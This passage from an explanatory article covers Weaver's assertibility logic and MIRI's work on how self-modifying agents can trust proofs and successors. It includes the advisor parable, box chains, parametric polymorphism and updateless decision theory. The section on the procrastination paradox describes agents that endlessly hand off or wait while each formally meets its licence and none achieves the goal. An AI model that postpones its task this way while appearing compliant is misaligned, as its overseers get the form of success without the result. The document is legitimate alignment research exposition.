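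Fallenstein then told a story to show why the agent may be right to hold back. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says that she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has carefully established that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning and states only theorems that the advisor has checked. You ask how the advisor proved it, and learn that the advisor heard it from her own advisor, who had heard it from his, and so on without end, in a world with an infinite past. Each person's "proof" is having verified that the previous person had one, so nobody has ever proved the theorem itself.

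If such a chain were acceptable, any theorem would be, including 0 = 1. The self-referential licence "A, or this sentence has a proof" failed in much the same way. Fallenstein concluded that something must decrease at each link as we go back along the chain, so that after finitely many links we reach someone who has proved the theorem. The strength of the formal system decreases if each advisor uses a weaker system than the one relying on it, but the researchers wanted to avoid that loss. Under Weaver's rule, the number of layers decreases instead. A prover that accepts A because it saw "A, 1584" on another screen has to display at least 1585. All the provers can use the same system, and someone at most 1585 links back must have proved A.

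Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to reply that this can go wrong only in an infinite world, and we probably live in a finite one. Fallenstein answered that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so if a way of trusting proofs breaks down in one, we may be able to turn the story into a formal contradiction. For example, Löb's theorem shows that PA becomes inconsistent if we add the assumption that everything provable in the enlarged system is true. Fallenstein pointed out that one could also derive this inconsistency by formalising the story of the advisors.

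### An unknown number of boxes

Fallenstein's post does not discuss the box rule, but the rule appears to have the same gap. This conclusion is an inference from Weaver's laws that neither Weaver nor Fallenstein stated.

□ⁿA stands for A with n boxes in front. Suppose the prover reasons in S□ and displays A whenever it has proved □ⁿA for some n, since any of these sentences would license the agent to act. When the agent sees A, it learns that □ⁿA has a proof for some n. Theorem 3.1 adds one box, so the agent can conclude that A is assertible to some degree, but not to which degree. Under the box rule, the agent can act on each □ⁿA but not on the statement "for some n, □ⁿA". The agent also can't remove the surplus boxes, because □□A → □A is not a law. When A is 0 = 1, that implication fails at stage 1 of Weaver's construction.

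This is a fairly mild exception to Weaver's claim to Muehlhauser that an agent able to reason about assertibility can do everything it intuitively ought to be allowed to do. The agent doesn't need the exact number of boxes, because capture lets it add more. If it knows that n is at most 1,000, it can add boxes until every case has the same number, and then act. The prover could also display the sentence it has actually proved, including the boxes.

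The same problem is why it matters that S□ has no release rule. Weaver left the rule out because it complicates Theorem 3.1. If a proof of A uses the rule k times, the theorem gives A with k + 1 boxes instead of one. An agent told only that A has a proof would then not know the number of boxes, and would have the same problem it first had with its assistant. It would have to ask for at least the length of the proof, which limits k.

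The designers could try to close the gap by letting the agent act on a proof of "for some n, □ⁿA", which is safe for arithmetical A if S is sound. Weaver's proof of Theorem 3.2 does not show this. For a false A, he rejects □ⁿA only at stage n, so some of these sentences remain unrejected at every stage, and he never rejects the statement that one of them holds. Adding one stage after all the finite ones is enough to fix this, and Weaver continued a similar construction past the finite stages in his paper on constructive concepts. At the added stage, □ⁿA has been rejected for every n, so "for some n, □ⁿA" is rejected too, and the axioms still pass the same checks. If S is sound, S□ therefore cannot prove this statement for a false arithmetical A.

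The same difficulty would then arise one level up. A prover that used the more generous licence could display A without indicating whether it had a definite number of boxes, only "some number", or a box in front of "some number". The designers would need labels that continue beyond the finite numbers, such as the ordinals, and Fallenstein suspected the solution would involve them. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a chain of advisors labelled with decreasing ordinals would still have to end with someone who had proved the theorem.

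## Building successors, and the danger of endless postponement

When an assistant reports a proof that the ship is safe, the agent knows which sentence the proof concerns, and the box rule lets it act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were mainly interested in a harder case, where the agent builds a successor that acts on its own. The agent cannot know what the successor will prove or do, so, as Weaver explains, it must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make.

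Weaver's cautious option is a successor that may prove theorems but not act on them. The original agent decides what to do about them, so the problem becomes one of naturalistic trust, which the box rule already handles. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the original agent can never hand over control.

### Ten agents and nine boxes

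Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved". If the agent and its successor both followed the box rule, the agent would not know how many boxes stood in front of G in the successor's proofs, so it could not rely on those proofs. Weaver avoids this by giving each agent a fixed number.

In the example he gave Muehlhauser, the first agent accepts nine boxes, meaning that it may take an action once it has proved "if I take this action, then □⁹G". It wants to build a successor that accepts only eight, and it has proved that the successor works as designed and will take some action. Whatever the action is, the successor will have a proof of "if I take this action, then □⁸G". Every theorem is assertible (Theorem 3.1), so this conditional is assertible. The successor takes the action, so by capture it is assertible that it does. The law for implication then puts one more box in front of □⁸G, giving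 □⁹G. The first agent may therefore build the successor, although it does not know which action the successor will take.

By the same argument, the successor can build an agent that accepts seven boxes, and so on down to an agent that accepts none. That last agent must prove that its action achieves G, so it cannot approve another agent like itself, because the argument would let it prove only □G. The chain has ten agents and nine handovers. All ten agents reason in the same formal system and can prove the same theorems, but each accepts one fewer box than the agent that built it.

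### Counting down from infinity

To get a chain that never ends, Weaver adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the system, with the axioms

κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1

for every i. Any finite number of these axioms can be true together. For the first hundred, let κ₁ be 100, κ₂ be 99, and so on down to κ₁₀₁, which is 0. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so adding all of them to a consistent system leaves it consistent. But no ordinary numbers satisfy the whole list. If κ₁ were 100, κ₁₀₂ would have to be −1. The constants can only stand for the "infinite" numbers of a nonstandard model, a structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic but also contains numbers larger than every ordinary one.

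Write □[κ₁]G for G with κ₁ boxes in front. The first agent, M₁, may take an action if it can prove that the action leads to □[κ₁]G. For its successor M₂ the requirement is □[κ₂]G, for M₃ it is □[κ₃]G, and so on. Weaver's derivation of M₁'s licence to activate M₂ follows the same course as the finite case:

1. M₁ has proved that M₂ takes an action only if there is a proof that the action leads to □[κ₂]G.
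2. M₁ has also proved that if it activates M₂, then M₂ will take some action.
3. So if M₁ activates M₂, there will be an action that M₂ takes and a proof that this action leads to □[κ₂]G.
4. By Theorem 3.1, it is assertible that the action leads to □[κ₂]G. By capture, it is also assertible that M₂ takes the action.
5. The law for implication gives □[κ₂]G with one more box. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, this is □[κ₁]G.

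The second step can be trivial. M₁ may already have a slow method that is certain to work and build M₂ to look for a faster one. Or the designers can define the goal so that an exhaustive search counts as success even if it finds nothing.

Each agent's requirement looks stricter than the previous agent's, which is why M₁ can accept M₂'s judgement. But the constants have no definite values, so renumbering them turns M₂'s requirement into M₁'s. Weaver concludes that the agents are equally strong. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. The chain of agents would then be finite, but too long for its end to matter.

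### A contradiction inside the box

Weaver assumes, without proof, that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 hold for the enlarged system. His own laws seem to imply that the two theorems cannot both hold for it, although he does not mention this. The system can prove that for every n there is a proof of "κ₁ is at least n", because the first n of the new axioms are enough to derive it. By Theorem 3.1, each of these sentences is assertible. The law for "every" then combines them into one assertible sentence, "κ₁ is at least as large as every number". But κ₁ + 1 is also a number, so this sentence implies 0 = 1. The system therefore proves □(0 = 1), which Theorem 3.2 was supposed to rule out.

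Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence becomes assertible, including G with any positive number of boxes. M₁ could then prove □[κ₁]G whatever it did, and every action would be permitted. The problem comes from combining a number larger than every ordinary one with a law under which the ordinary numbers are the only numbers. One could try to restrict the law for "every" to sentences that do not mention the constants, but Weaver's proof of Theorem 3.1 uses that law. The finite chain does not need the constants, so this argument does not affect it.

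### The button that nobody presses

Even if someone repaired the system, an infinite chain would face another difficulty, which Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates it with an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. At each step, the agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is achieved, so it waits. At the next step its situation is exactly the same, so it waits again, and the button is never pressed.

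Weaver told Muehlhauser that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since proved a theorem that makes the problem precise. The theorem concerns an infinite series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which contains PA and proves that the next one is sound. It shows that such theories have only nonstandard models, which means they prove falsehoods about the ordinary numbers.

The button example shows why. Suppose agent n waits if Tₙ proves that somebody will press the button after step n, and otherwise presses it. Tₙ can prove that agent n + 1 will either press the button or wait, and that if it waits, Tₙ₊₁ proves that somebody will press the button after step n + 1. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it proves that somebody will press the button after step n in either case. So agent n waits. This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses the button, although every theory in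 the series proves that somebody will. In a nonstandard model somebody does press the button, but only at a "step" after all the ordinary ones.

The theorem does not apply directly to Weaver's chain, because his agents all use the same system, and that system proves its theorems assertible rather than true. The chain still allows endless postponement. M₁ only has to know that M₂ will take some action, and activating M₃ is an action. M₂ can justify activating M₃ by the same derivation, M₃ can then activate M₄, and this can continue without end, with every agent meeting its requirement and none achieving G.

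The promise of □[κ₁]G does not prevent endless postponement. In the construction behind Theorem 3.2, Weaver waits until stage k to reject a false sentence with k boxes in front of it. Since κ₁ is larger than every ordinary number, he would never reach the stage for rejecting □[κ₁]G. But in the finite chain, postponement has to stop after nine handovers, because the last agent may act only if it can prove G itself. Fallenstein's parable of the thesis advisors had led to the same condition, that something must run out as we follow the chain.

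### Weaver's own assessment

Weaver did not present the infinite chain as a finished solution. He wrote in the paper that the problem as posed probably had no standard solution, and the theorem confirmed his suspicion. In his February 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, he said that "something essential is missing from our current problem description" and that researchers should look for ways to change it.

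Among the existing approaches, he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism to his own. In it, all agents use one theory with a single constant κ, which may be any natural number. By an axiom scheme of this theory, any statement it proves about κ is true of κ − 1, provided that κ is not 0. Suppose the goal is for a ship to stay intact for κ more seconds, and handing over to a successor takes one second. The successor proves that the ship will last κ seconds after it takes over. The first agent can conclude only that the ship will last κ − 1 seconds after the handover, but the handover itself takes one second, so the total is κ. Because the successor uses the same theory, it can build its own successor in the same way.

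This theory is true of the ordinary numbers. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so everything the theory proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, so everything the theory proves is true for κ = 1 as well, and the same reasoning extends to each larger number. The theory also stops the agents from putting off pressing the button. If someone has to press it within κ seconds, an agent cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, because κ might be 0.

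Muehlhauser also asked how research so distant from software could be useful. Weaver compared it to pure mathematics, where occasionally a piece of work becomes very important but most does not, and it is hard to predict which will.

### MIRI's later research on proof-based agents

Another way around the theorem is to ask for less than full soundness. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, from the December 2013 workshop, describes a construction developed with Paul Christiano. Theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, PA can check by calculation that any particular n does not encode such a proof, so each theory proves the next one consistent. All the theories are also sound.

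Consistency is enough for some goals. One is that the world is never destroyed, provided that for each time t a calculation can settle whether it has been destroyed by then. If Tₙ₊₁ falsely proved that an action was safe, the world would be destroyed by some time t. PA could verify this by calculation, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so an agent using Tₙ can rely on a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. The method does not work for the button, because no single calculation can show that nobody will ever press it.

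In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares called this result more promising than a simpler method in which each theory is ZFC plus some number of layers of soundness axioms. An agent that starts with seven layers can rewrite itself only seven times. Weaver's finite chain has a similar limit, although his agents lose no theorems along the way. Fallenstein and Soares neither cite Weaver nor use assertibility. They concluded that a fully satisfying solution remained an open problem, and observed that the Löbian obstacle has an advantage in the button example, because an agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot justify waiting and so presses the button.

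MIRI made the subject a main topic of its research programme under the name Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defined it as the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. An agent can't predict a cleverer successor's actions in detail, because it would then be as clever as the successor, so it has to reason about them in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares published a report on the topic in January 2015. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of such abstract reasoning. The abstract does not mention Weaver or assertibility.

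The post *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop in July 2015, discusses Weaver's proposal under the name "box-ignoring system". The proposal solves what the post calls the notebook problem, in which an agent proves something difficult, writes it in a notebook and reads the note a week later. This is another case of naturalistic trust, with the agent's past self in place of the assistant.

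The imitation problem is harder. An agent facing a difficult decision sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. It knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, so it would like to save time by taking the same action. Weaver's system does not allow this, again because the number of boxes is unknown, though the post leaves open whether a clever fix exists. One commenter doubted that the agent should imitate at all, because if someone known for perfect predictions told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, it would conclude that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. The author responded by adding the requirement that the copy decide without imitating anyone else.

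The post also says that Weaver's system does not solve the original Löbian obstacle. This is true of the box rule alone, but the post does not discuss his chains of successors. It says that parametric polymorphism, by then renamed model polymorphism, avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. But that approach does not solve the imitation problem either, because the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about later decisions but not about the one it faces now.

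### From proofs to expected value

Fallenstein and Soares had already found almost the same procrastination paradox in a system by Christiano and others that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. In their 2025 work, Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises expected value would ever prefer to modify itself, rather than whether an agent can prove that its successor will succeed.

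Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai in 2009. Such an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew what situation it would be in. In one version, UDT 1.1, it chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the value of a plan depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. A plan that includes self-modification is then worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles all its actions in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

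In the other version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, knowing only that it will follow the same rule in other situations. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself either, but they need stronger assumptions. Each modification may change the response to only one observation, and it may not force a further modification. This excludes the endless chains that Weaver and MIRI had studied. The agent's choices in different situations must also be compatible with each other. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it knew which choice that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this assumption nearly defeats the purpose.

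A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this last assumption. It considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards. Under certain conditions, the average error in its estimates and the average advantage it sees in modifying itself both tend to zero. One version of the result requires particular relations between the agent's choices in different situations. Another instead has the agent commit to trying every combination of actions indefinitely, though less and less often, which an agent that makes only one decision cannot do. The limit on self-modification remains, and the note lists weakening it as an open question.

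Neither the 2025 paper nor the later note cites Weaver, and neither result needs an assertibility predicate. An agent that compares expected values never has to infer A from "there is a proof of A", but it needs good estimates of how well it will choose later.
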